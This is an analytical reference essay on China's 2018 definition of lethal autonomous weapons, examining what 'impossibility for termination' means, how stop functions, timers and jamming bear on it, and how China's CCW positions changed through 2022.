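# "Impossibility for termination" in China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons

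## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and China's paper of April 2018

In a paper of April 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by five characteristics. One of them is "impossibility for termination", which means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. China submitted the paper to a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under a UN arms treaty to discuss whether such weapons need new international rules. The states in the group do not agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, and China's definition is much harder to meet than most.

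*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, defines LAWS in the usual way, as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has turned them on. Under China's definition, unlike this one, it matters whether a person can still call the weapon off.

### The treaty and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1981. It is an umbrella treaty whose bans and restrictions are set out in protocols, which states can add over time. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, list five protocols. The original three deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States later added one on blinding lasers and another on unexploded ordnance left behind by wars. At the end of 2018 the convention had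 125 parties, which meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years.

Autonomous weapons came to the CCW from the UN's human rights bodies. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them to the Human Rights Council. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls in a piece for the Carnegie Council that she urged member states to move the subject to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Sixteen countries there supported taking it up under the CCW. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first discussed the weapons in November 2017.

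Any interested state can take part in the talks, along with UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against these weapons, and the report is the campaign's own record of that week.

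The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal goes through only if no state objects. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls this an effective veto for every state. Boulanin and colleagues report that in November 2018 Russia insisted on cutting the group's meeting time for the next year from ten days to seven, and the cut went through. The CCW's revised protocol on landmines stopped short of a ban, and the states that wanted one had to negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention.

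No treaty on armed conflict defines an autonomous weapon, as Lewis (2020) points out in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, so the definition of LAWS that the group settles on would determine what a new protocol covers. At the April 2018 session, according to the UN's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations considered an existing defensive weapon that counters rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Automation makes the weapon fast enough to do this, while human operators supervise it and can intervene. A ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves might cover this system, depending on how much the operators do, but a ban on weapons that nobody can stop would not. Delegations also discussed more generally whether systems with a manual override or a self-destruct function belonged in the group's mandate.

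The definition also affects when negotiations can begin. Boulanin and colleagues describe Russia and the United States as reluctant to open negotiations before the group had a working definition. Other delegations saw no reason to wait, and some argued that states should first decide what they want to forbid and then define it. But because every state has a veto, those that want a definition first can block negotiations until the group agrees on one.

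### China's paper of December 2016

China sided early with those who wanted to agree on a definition first. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) opens by calling definition and scope the precondition for discussing anything else. It lists what a definition would have to settle: how to measure levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and from remote control, and what part humans play. China wanted strict terms for the human role, and it dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase that many other states and campaigners favour, as too vague. It did not yet offer a definition of its own.

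The rest of the paper is critical of the weapons. China held that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to LAWS in principle but would be hard to apply in practice. It doubted that such systems could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. It also expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. In China's view, national legal reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and are not binding. China also warned that LAWS would lower the cost of going to war and so make wars more frequent.

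The paper concluded from this that there was a legal gap, and it supported a binding protocol "on issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers.

China has since returned to the model of the fourth CCW protocol, which forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol took effect in 1998, and both China and the United States have joined it, as The National Interest's *Is China's New 'Laser' Rifle the Ultimate Weapon or a Paper Tiger?* notes. States agreed on it before blinding lasers had become an ordinary weapon of war, which makes it the obvious precedent for acting early on a new technology. It is also narrow. Armies may still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring range, and the protocol does not ban developing or producing blinding lasers. A state that proposes to treat autonomous weapons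 "like blinding lasers" is therefore proposing early action, but against a narrowly defined weapon and mainly against its use.

### The paper of April 2018

The second Chinese paper carries the UN number CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7 and the date 11 April 2018, in the middle of the GGE's session of 9 to 13 April. Here China answered its own question of 2016. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted the answer within the week. Elsa Kania studied the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. LAWS, on China's account, have these characteristics:

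- Lethality.
- Autonomy, by which China meant an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of carrying out a task.
- Impossibility for termination, which means that after the start nobody has any way "to terminate the device".
- Indiscriminate effect, meaning that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution, in that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and comes to do more than it was built for, "in a way exceeding human expectations".

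Kania's list does not explain lethality. An article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, explains it as a sufficient payload and the means to kill. This characteristic probably excludes the fewest systems, because almost any armed system can kill. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that lethality depends mostly on how people use a thing. A household hammer, for example, is lethal or harmless depending on who swings it and at what.

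If a weapon needs all five characteristics to count, the other four exclude a lot. Autonomy has to hold during the "entire process", so a weapon is excluded if a person controls any stage of its task. It is also excluded if someone can shut it down, though the practical meaning of this condition is less obvious than it looks and is discussed in the next section. A weapon that attacks only certain kinds of target fails the test of indiscriminate effect, and one whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory fails the test of evolution.

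In its 2016 paper, China worried that LAWS might be unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and treated this as a reason to regulate them. In 2018 it made the inability to discriminate part of the definition of LAWS. A system that tries to tell soldiers from civilians but does it badly was therefore a central worry under the first paper and arguably falls outside the second. The condition about termination is new, as nothing in the 2016 paper concerned whether anyone could stop the weapon.

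In 2018 China used the five characteristics to define all LAWS. It did not distinguish "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons until 2022. Under the 2022 scheme, a weapon that people can switch off is still an autonomous weapon, of the kind that states should regulate. Under the 2018 text, the same weapon does not count as LAWS, so a group with a mandate to discuss LAWS would have no obvious reason to discuss it.

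It is less clear whether China meant the list to be complete. Kania lists the five characteristics without suggesting that there could be more, as do Boulanin and colleagues. But in the restatement that the UN (2022) circulated four years later, China said the characteristics include these five but are not limited to them. If a weapon must have every characteristic to fall within the category, adding a sixth would narrow the category further.

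China wrote that human-machine interaction helps to prevent indiscriminate killing and maiming "caused by breakaway from human control". The UN chair's summary of the week contains very similar words, not attributed to any country, next to a remark that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" still need clarification. China had made the same complaint more strongly in 2016. Kania also reports that China urged all countries to take precautions and to refrain from indiscriminate use against civilians.

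The paper also raises a competing concern. China stressed the importance of artificial intelligence for development and wanted no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". A narrow definition serves that aim well because it keeps most military uses of AI outside any ban. The 2016 paper had asked for a binding protocol, but the 2018 paper asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply.

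China also pressed its view at the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists China as the first state to speak on characterisation, on 9 April. The UN summary records that the group also discussed a "stop button", which would end a weapon's operation, as a possible characteristic. The group felt it could leave this for later, along with lethality and the extent of self-learning, because it did not need to agree on every characteristic at the outset. Within two days, it had thus postponed questions about three of China's five characteristics.

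Elsewhere in the same summary, delegations said that operators must keep the capacity to intervene and to disengage a system if necessary. They regarded the ability to stop a weapon as a requirement for every acceptable weapon. In China's definition, the inability to stop a weapon is one of several conditions it must meet before the rules for LAWS apply to it. Both positions favour weapons that people can stop, but only the delegations' position implies that a weapon is objectionable simply because people cannot stop it.

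### The call for a ban on use

On 13 April, the last day of the session, China's delegation went further than its paper, dated 11 April, by announcing a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The campaign added China to its list of countries in favour of a ban, which grew to 26 that week. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list. Wareham records that the other four, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Israel explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law.

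Campaigners then asked the delegation what it wanted to ban, and it said use, but not development or production. Kania cites the campaign's report that the delegation itself stressed this limit. Possession does not come up in these exchanges, but a ban on use alone would allow it too. A state could design, test, mass-produce and stockpile such a weapon without breaking the proposed rule. Other weapons treaties go much further. The anti-personnel mine treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW, bans use, stockpiling, production and transfer.

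China's position was closer to the blinding-laser protocol, which also does not prohibit development or production. China's proposed ban on use alone was narrower, because the protocol also forbids transfer. A practical objection to such a ban is that if states may build and store a weapon, compliance in wartime depends on their restraint when they have the most reason to abandon it. Still, a promise not to use a weapon has some value, and in April 2018 the other four permanent members were unwilling to negotiate even that.

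How much China would have given up depends on which weapons the ban covered. The statement referred to "fully autonomous" systems, which Boulanin and colleagues take to mean systems with the paper's five characteristics. If so, China offered not to use a weapon that kills regardless of target, that its own commanders cannot recall, and that develops in ways they did not foresee. China would have given up little if Kania is right that its military was unlikely to want to field such a weapon, given how strongly its command culture favours central control.

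On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of an upcoming drone swarm contest to evaluate advances in fully autonomous swarms and explore new ideas for fighting with them. Kania cited the two announcements together as a sign that China's diplomacy was unlikely to keep it from building its own autonomous weapons. That seems a fair inference, though the announcements did not contradict each other. The contest was a form of development, which China had expressly excluded from its ban, and a swarm that its operators can call back would not have been a LAWS under the definition China had submitted two days before.

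## What it means that a weapon cannot be terminated

China explained "impossibility for termination" in a single clause. The 2018 version, which Kania quoted in Lawfare, is "once started there is no way to terminate the device". The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) replaces "the device" with "the operation". It does not explain the change or give an example of a weapon that meets the condition.

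The new word may make a small difference. Suppose an operator recalls a drone mid-mission, and it flies home with its engine and software running. The operator has ended the operation but has not terminated the device, at least until it lands. Under the 2018 wording, someone could argue that only a shutdown counts as termination.

The phrase "no way" cannot be entirely literal in either version. An army can shoot down its own drone or blow up its own mine, and every battery eventually runs out. If these counted as ways to terminate a weapon, no weapon would meet the condition. China presumably had a narrower set of methods in mind, but the clause does not specify them.

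### Running without people and being unstoppable

China lists autonomy, the absence of "human intervention and control", as a separate characteristic. If "control" includes the mere ability to stop a weapon, a fully autonomous weapon is unstoppable by definition and the termination condition adds almost nothing. The two conditions differ only if autonomy means that no one intervenes during the task, and impossibility for termination means that no one could stop the weapon even if they tried.

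American policy draws the same distinction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous, although their operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. An operator might watch such a weapon for an hour without intervening, but could stop it at any point.

A weapon can also be impossible to stop even when people choose its target. Once a gun crew fires an ordinary artillery shell, for example, nobody can call it back. This rarely troubles anyone, because the shell lands soon afterwards and the situation at the target has little time to change. There is much more time for change when a weapon searches for targets over several hours. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the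 Red Cross (ICRC), argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make while it is active would be lawful. Being able to stop the weapon is a safeguard against circumstances they failed to foresee.

### Ways of stopping a weapon

There are roughly four ways to stop a weapon after launch:

- An operator can abort an attack. The weapon breaks off from its target but stays active, and may go on to find another.
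- An operator can recall the platform, if it is a drone, boat or vehicle that is able to return.
- An operator can switch the weapon off remotely. A ground robot will simply halt, but a drone that loses power will fall, with its warhead, on whatever is below.
- A built-in timer or self-destruct mechanism can end the weapon's activity after a set period. People choose the period before launch and cannot revise it afterwards.

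Aborting, recalling and switching off a weapon all require a working link between it and the operator. A timer still works when the link fails, but it cannot respond to events. If refugees enter the area ten minutes after launch, a two-hour timer will not shut the weapon down early.

China's clause does not specify which of these methods is enough, who must be able to use it, or at what point in the weapon's operation. A distant headquarters might be able to stop a weapon when the soldier who launched it cannot. Operators can call off many guided weapons early in flight, but hardly any in the last fraction of a second. China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons, which people can suspend "at any time", does not clarify how literally to take that phrase.

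The clause also gives no standard of reliability. On a literal reading, a weapon whose stop command works one time in ten would fall outside the category, because there is still "a way" to terminate it.

Timers are the hardest to classify. If a weapon will destroy itself after an hour and nobody can intervene before then, its operation will end without a person being able to end it. The verb "to terminate" perhaps suggests that a person must do it, in which case a timer would not count. That is a weak basis for a legal distinction, and a government that wanted to keep a weapon out of the category could fit a timer and argue that it does count.

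### What existing rules require

Negotiators have dealt with timers before, under the same convention. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) regulates landmines, which can stay active unattended for years. The protocol relies mostly on automatic mechanisms. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine, while a self-neutralization mechanism leaves it intact but makes it inoperable. A self-deactivating mine stops working once an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. None of these requires anyone to act after the mine is laid.

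Under the protocol, anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery must always have self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Other anti-personnel mines need both too, unless soldiers lay them in a marked, monitored area with fencing or other protection that keeps civilians out, and clear them before abandoning the area. A narrow exception of up to 72 hours covers some mines that spray fragments in one direction, if they are right next to the unit that laid them. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

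The protocol's technical annex also limits failure rates. At most 10% of the anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with the back-up feature at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 of them could therefore comply even if 1,000 were intact after 30 days and ten still worked after 120. China's clause has no such limits, so there is no way to tell how often a stop function may fail and still count.

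Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which sets them off when someone tampers with them. The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine itself has stopped working.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines. It requires other weapons with autonomous functions to be designed to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement" or get further input from an operator before continuing. An automatic stop is therefore acceptable, as it is for mines. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the earlier version of the directive limited only the time. Scharre also noted that testing must now only "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, whereas the earlier version required testing to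 "ensure" it.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, but those that are can skip this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. All weapons covered by the directive need clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

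A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that the existing procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination" and warned that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and civilians.

The Red Cross emphasizes timing more. ICRC (2019), a paper for the UN talks, called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" and added that the design must allow "meaningful, timely, human intervention". ICRC (2021), the organization's formal position, recommended binding rules requiring timely intervention and deactivation for every autonomous weapon that states do not ban outright. The 2026 ICRC paper added self-destruction or self-neutralization "where necessary", so the Red Cross now accepts an automatic stop in some cases but still wants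 human supervision.

### Missing and failed stop functions

A weapon may be unstoppable because its designers included no way to stop it, or because the way they included fails when an operator needs it. China's clause fits the first case better. It describes a weapon after someone has started it, whatever the enemy does, so an inspector could in principle check the design against it. If failures counted too, the same drone would fall under the clause near an enemy jammer but not elsewhere, and the commander might not know in advance whether it would.

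A good argument for counting failures anyway is that people near the target are in the same danger whether the drone has no receiver or an enemy is blocking the signal. Where both sides jam constantly, a commander should expect the link to fail, and a stop function that depends on it offers little protection. Directive 3000.09 takes some account of this. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and it directs designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to acceptable levels.

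An attack can also happen too fast for an operator to use the stop function. Suppose a defensive gun detects an object three kilometers away, approaching at 300 meters per second. The object will arrive in ten seconds, and the gun has to fire well before then. If the object is a friendly aircraft, the operator has only a few seconds to realize this and cancel. According to the ICRC, operators of existing defensive systems of this kind can cancel or suspend an attack. But as response times shrink, a weapon might have a stop button that nobody could press in time. If China's wording refers only to design, such a weapon would not be "impossible to terminate," but it would fail the ICRC's requirement of timely intervention.

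Jamming also gives militaries a reason to build weapons that need no link. A jammer uses noise to drown out the radio signal between a drone and its operator, so designers have to decide beforehand what the drone will do when it loses the signal. They can make it turn back or land, which is safest for bystanders, but then an enemy with a good enough jammer can defeat every attack. Or they can let it continue on its own sensors, but then the operator can no longer call it off. According to a Congressional Research Service primer that USNI News (2021) published, the expected military benefit of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are "degraded" or "denied" and traditional systems might not work.

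A stop command can be a weakness, because an enemy who forges it can disable the weapon. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires protection against tampering and cyberattack as well as ways for operators to deactivate the system.

All this is a reason to build weapons that can work without a link, but such a weapon could still have a timer, or a receiver that accepts a stop command whenever the signal gets through. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, wrote that no militaries appeared interested in weapons that "entirely remove the possibility of termination by a human operator". That seems plausible for large and expensive systems, which commanders want to get back. It is less obvious for a cheap, expendable drone on a heavily jammed front, where a receiver adds weight and cost and may never pick up a command. Kania's claim also holds only if one excludes mines, which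 the ICRC classes as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

### Four cases

The termination condition gives different results for a landmine, for two versions of the same drone, and for a swarm. (A weapon that meets this condition may still lack China's other four characteristics.)

Nobody can switch off a buried, pressure-triggered landmine from a distance. If it has no timer, it stays live until something sets it off or someone clears it. On the more natural reading, such a mine meets China's condition, even though it may contain no electronics. If clearance counted as termination, any weapon that people can reach and dismantle would be terminable. A scattered mine that destroys itself within 30 days meets the condition only if a timer does not count as a means of termination. During those 30 days, a commander who learns that villagers are coming back can warn them but cannot turn the mine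 off.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. If it has no receiver, nobody can stop it after launch, so it meets China's condition unless a timer or an empty battery counts as termination. Some real systems come close to this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025 that can operate where radio control is impossible. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars. The ability to attack without an operator is evidence of autonomy, but it does not show that nobody can stop the weapon. China's test depends on whether the drone would accept a recall command if the radio worked, which is unclear from these descriptions.

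If the same munition has an abort link that an enemy has jammed, it does not meet the condition when only the design matters, because it has a stop function. It does meet the condition if the situation in the field matters, at least while the jamming lasts. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could adjust their course and carry on after losing radio contact. In both cases a human operator had already chosen the target or group of targets, so losing the link removed only the chance to reconsider.

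According to a 2021 UN report, Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have attacked retreating forces and supply convoys in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, said that a human operator carries out the strikes. Even if the analysts are right, the missing connection does not show whether the drones had an abort function that operators could have used if connected.

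A swarm with a shutdown command seems to be the easiest case, because an operator can stop it and so it does not meet the condition that termination be impossible. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets together under a single operator. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

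Stopping a swarm reliably is difficult because the shutdown command has to reach every drone. Suppose a swarm has 100 drones, each with an independent 95% chance of receiving and executing the command. On average, five will keep operating, and the chance that all 100 stop is about 0.6%. Even if each drone's chance is 99.9%, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one continues. Whether the swarm is "terminable" depends on whether "device" in China's definition means the whole swarm or each drone, and on how many drones can keep operating before the command no longer counts as a way to stop the swarm.

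## 2018 to 2023: the charge that the definition is too narrow, and China's restatement

Elsa Kania objected to China's definition in the same April 2018 article that quoted it. On her reading of the five characteristics, a highly autonomous weapon would not count as LAWS if it had a failsafe that let someone shut it down after a malfunction. Neither would a weapon that kept even limited human involvement and could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Banning only the weapons that met the definition might be symbolic, she wrote, and would implicitly legitimize the others, including some fully autonomous weapons.

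The failsafe is the more damaging example because engineers have ordinary reasons to fit one. Prototypes malfunction, and nobody wants to lose an expensive drone or have it hit friendly troops. A state that fitted failsafes for these reasons would put most of its autonomous weapons outside China's definition, even without meaning to. Kania assumed that a failsafe counts as a way to terminate the weapon. That is the natural reading if a person triggers the failsafe, but it is less certain if the weapon shuts itself down.

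### Broader definitions from the Chinese military

Kania contrasted the definition with an entry in the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary of terms. The entry defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. As she quoted it, the entry does not cover whether the weapon learns or whether anyone can stop it. The two definitions barely overlap, because a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets, as the dictionary requires, probably fails the 2018 test of killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".

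The two definitions don't quite contradict each other. A government can reasonably want a treaty definition, which sets out what states will give up, to be narrower than a dictionary definition that names a technology for officers. Kania concluded only that China's diplomats and its military may think differently about these weapons, and she acknowledged that military thinking had changed since 2011.

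Some Chinese military academics wanted a broad definition for arms control too, though they did not speak for the military. In 2020 Long Kun and Xu Nengwu favoured the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a Chinese-language paper for that year's expert meeting, the ICRC called this definition broad and acknowledged that it includes some existing weapons. It saw this as an advantage because states can then consider real weapons when they judge what is acceptable. Under this approach, the ability to stop a weapon is not part of the definition and matters only when states decide what rules the weapon should meet.

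Kania doubted that China's military would take full advantage of the narrow definition. Its command culture prizes centralized control, and she thought that an organization reluctant to give its own people much autonomy would be even more reluctant to give it to machines. The military seemed less averse to having a human "on" the loop, who supervises a weapon without directly controlling it. A weapon that this supervisor can call off falls outside the 2018 definition, so China's proposed ban would not cover the kind of autonomous weapon that its military would most plausibly want.

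More recent work supports Kania on control. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), which maps what official, military and academic sources in China say about the subject, identifies Party-led human control and the strategic use of ambiguity as defining principles. Kania had also suspected that the ambiguity was strategic. But a preference for control does not guarantee it. In a paper for Brookings (2020), Kania warned that the Chinese military, in pursuit of a technological advantage, could rush to deploy weapons that are "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" in real operations. Even if its stop function rarely worked, such a weapon might still fall outside the definition, which sets no standard of reliability.

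### The call for suspension in 2021

In December 2021 China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW's sixth review conference. The paper requires human control over weapons of this kind and adds that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". China was now asking all states to provide a stop function, which in its 2018 paper had only excluded a weapon from the definition.

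The sentence requires human control outright, but for suspension it requires only that states make efforts. A government that tried to build a reliable abort link and failed could therefore say that it had complied. "Suspension" is also weaker than "termination", because a suspended attack can be resumed. China did not explain why it changed the word.

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) cites this paper as support for a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that humans cannot suspend. That reading seems too generous, because China asked only for "self-restraint" in research and development. It hoped for norms based on broad consensus but did not propose a treaty against developing any weapon.

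### The working paper of July 2022

The following summer, China combined the five characteristics and the idea of suspension in one working paper, WP.6. Paragraphs 5 to 7 limit the subject to weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities". China saw no humanitarian concern in a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone, for example, if its autonomy played no part in killing. In paragraph 8, China asked the GGE to distinguish autonomous weapons from automatic and remote-controlled ones, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons for use against equipment from those for use against people.

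China makes its main argument against a broad ban in paragraph 9. It describes a "killing chain" that runs from observation through orientation and decision to action, and argues that a weapon that is autonomous at some of these links will not necessarily have indiscriminate effects. General prohibitions could therefore undermine countries' legitimate defence, and even their right to use the technology peacefully. In paragraph 10, China instead proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It adds that this would not hamper further discussion of how to define LAWS.

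The new scheme addresses part of Kania's objection, since a weapon with a failsafe is now at least open to regulation. Her other point still holds, because the ban itself would cover no more than it did in 2018.

Paragraph 11 restates the five characteristics with small changes in wording. The termination clause now refers to "the operation", although China's explanations of the fourth and fifth characteristics still refer to "the device". "Indiscriminate effect" became "indiscriminate killing", though the explanation still covers maiming. These changes are weak grounds for any conclusion, because the copy that China (2022) prepared for the July session is labelled "Unofficial Translation", and a translator may have chosen the English nouns.

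According to paragraph 12, weapons with "all of the five characteristics" are clearly "anti-human", and states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit them, following the example of the blinding-laser protocol. In 2018 the delegation had limited its proposed ban to use. The 2022 paper does not repeat that limit, but the blinding-laser protocol does not cover development or production either, so China may have meant much the same. China also invited more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution, but not for termination. This left open how reliable a stop function must be and whether a timer is enough.

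In paragraph 13, acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control". People can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China dropped its 2021 reference to "efforts", which makes the wording stricter. But in paragraph 14 China lets countries decide on their own measures in light of their national situation. In 2016 China complained that national weapon reviews vary and bind nobody, and the same objection applies to these measures.

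### Canada's question about lethality

The GGE discussed the paper on 25 July 2022. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reported on that day's discussion for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which opposes these weapons. Canada questioned China's emphasis on lethality, which could allow the production and use of non-lethal autonomous weapons. China insisted that the five features must be taken together and that none can be singled out, so it saw no problem with including lethality.

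Canada joined Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in sponsoring a March 2022 proposal for non-binding principles and good practices rather than a sweeping ban (Anand and Puscas, 2023, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

China's answer supports the cumulative reading, on which a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics at once. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, reads the paper the same way. But the answer does not resolve Canada's concern and, if anything, confirms it, because a weapon that maims without killing could escape the ban even if it had the other four characteristics. Blinding lasers, China's favourite precedent, destroy eyesight but need not kill anyone, so they might lack the first of the five characteristics.

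China could reply that the GGE's mandate covers only lethal weapons. Russia made that argument the same day, after Cuba raised concerns about Russia's focus on lethality. Venezuela responded that non-lethal weapons need regulation too, because the risk of indiscriminate use remains.

China's two categories were not unusual in themselves. Acheson reports that the vast majority of participating states supported banning some systems and regulating others, but disagreed about which to ban. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". That ban is not very broad either, since a government could argue that an officer has some control over nearly any weapon. But it would not exclude a weapon merely because its software does not learn.

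### Weapons in neither category

Suppose a state builds an armed ground robot that shoots at anything warm within range. Nobody directs it or can stop it, and its software never changes. Because the robot lacks evolution, it is not unacceptable on the cumulative reading. It is not acceptable either, because nobody controls it or can suspend it, and it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It therefore falls outside both the category China proposed to ban and the one it proposed to regulate.

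The robot is one of many cases that fit neither category. If we consider only lethal weapons and treat each of the other four characteristics as either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and only the one with all four present is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, stoppable and able to discriminate, so only evolution can vary, which allows at most two combinations. At least 13 of the 16 therefore belong to neither category. Some of the 13 may describe weapons that nobody would build, but a two-category scheme should not leave so many combinations unclassified.

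Partial control creates more of these cases. Suppose operators can abort a missile during the first minute of its flight but not in the last ten seconds. Termination is not impossible, but on a literal reading nobody can suspend the missile "at any time".

The gap may matter little for the ground robot, because a weapon that can only attack indiscriminately is unlawful with or without a new protocol. Commenting on the European paper in the same discussion, Canada pointed out that states are already obliged not to develop or use weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law.

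China's 2022 paper leaves unclear whether a government could deploy a loitering munition that has no receiver and attacks only radars. The munition discriminates fairly well, so existing law does not plainly forbid it. China's ban would not cover it either, because it lacks two of the five characteristics, indiscriminate killing and evolution. But nobody can suspend it after launch, so it does not fit China's description of an acceptable weapon.

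One way to close the gap is to read paragraph 13 as a set of requirements for every autonomous weapon outside the ban. States would then have to make each one suspendable at any time or give it up. This reading fits the 2021 paper, but oddly, the regulations would exclude far more weapons than the ban does. The stricter standard would also have weaker enforcement, because China wanted a legal instrument only for unacceptable weapons and left the rest to national measures.

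### Whether "not limited to" changes the ban

China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five it listed. On the cumulative reading, adding a sixth characteristic would narrow the ban. For example, if states added the ability to coordinate with other weapons, a weapon that had the original five characteristics but worked alone would no longer be banned.

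But this conflicts with paragraph 12, in which China treats weapons with all five characteristics as clearly dangerous and suitable for prohibition. If those five are enough, a sixth cannot be necessary, so the phrase, read with paragraph 12, does not narrow the ban.

Whether it widens the ban is less clear. It would do so only if an additional characteristic could make a weapon unacceptable, either alone or in combination with fewer than all five. The wording of paragraph 12 allows this, since China wrote that the five together are sufficient but did not write that nothing else could be. China's answer to Canada suggests otherwise, because it rejected taking the features separately.

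Perhaps China only wanted to reserve the right to add to the list as the technology develops. Other states could still use the phrase as a basis for proposing that a lethal weapon nobody can stop is unacceptable, whether or not it learns. The text does not exclude such a proposal, but China could block it under the consensus rule.

### China's case for a narrow ban

Chinese diplomats do not accept that the definition is narrow. For *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. The delegates expected rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the ban addresses a near-term threat.

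The delegates may well be right about oversight, but that is only one of the five characteristics. A weapon can operate with no human oversight and still accept a stop command, attack only tanks and run on fixed software. The ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics, and militaries have little reason to want one.

Bode and colleagues credit the definition with conceptual clarity but say that it sets an "extremely high threshold" for regulation. They note that other states that support a ban prefer to identify the weapons by their autonomy and the degree of human control. They attribute China's support for a ban mainly to geopolitics, particularly the fear that more advanced states will use such weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony. If that fear is the motive, the five characteristics are poorly suited to addressing it, because the Pentagon's own directive already requires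 procedures for deactivating autonomous functions, and an American weapon that complied with it would probably fall outside China's ban.

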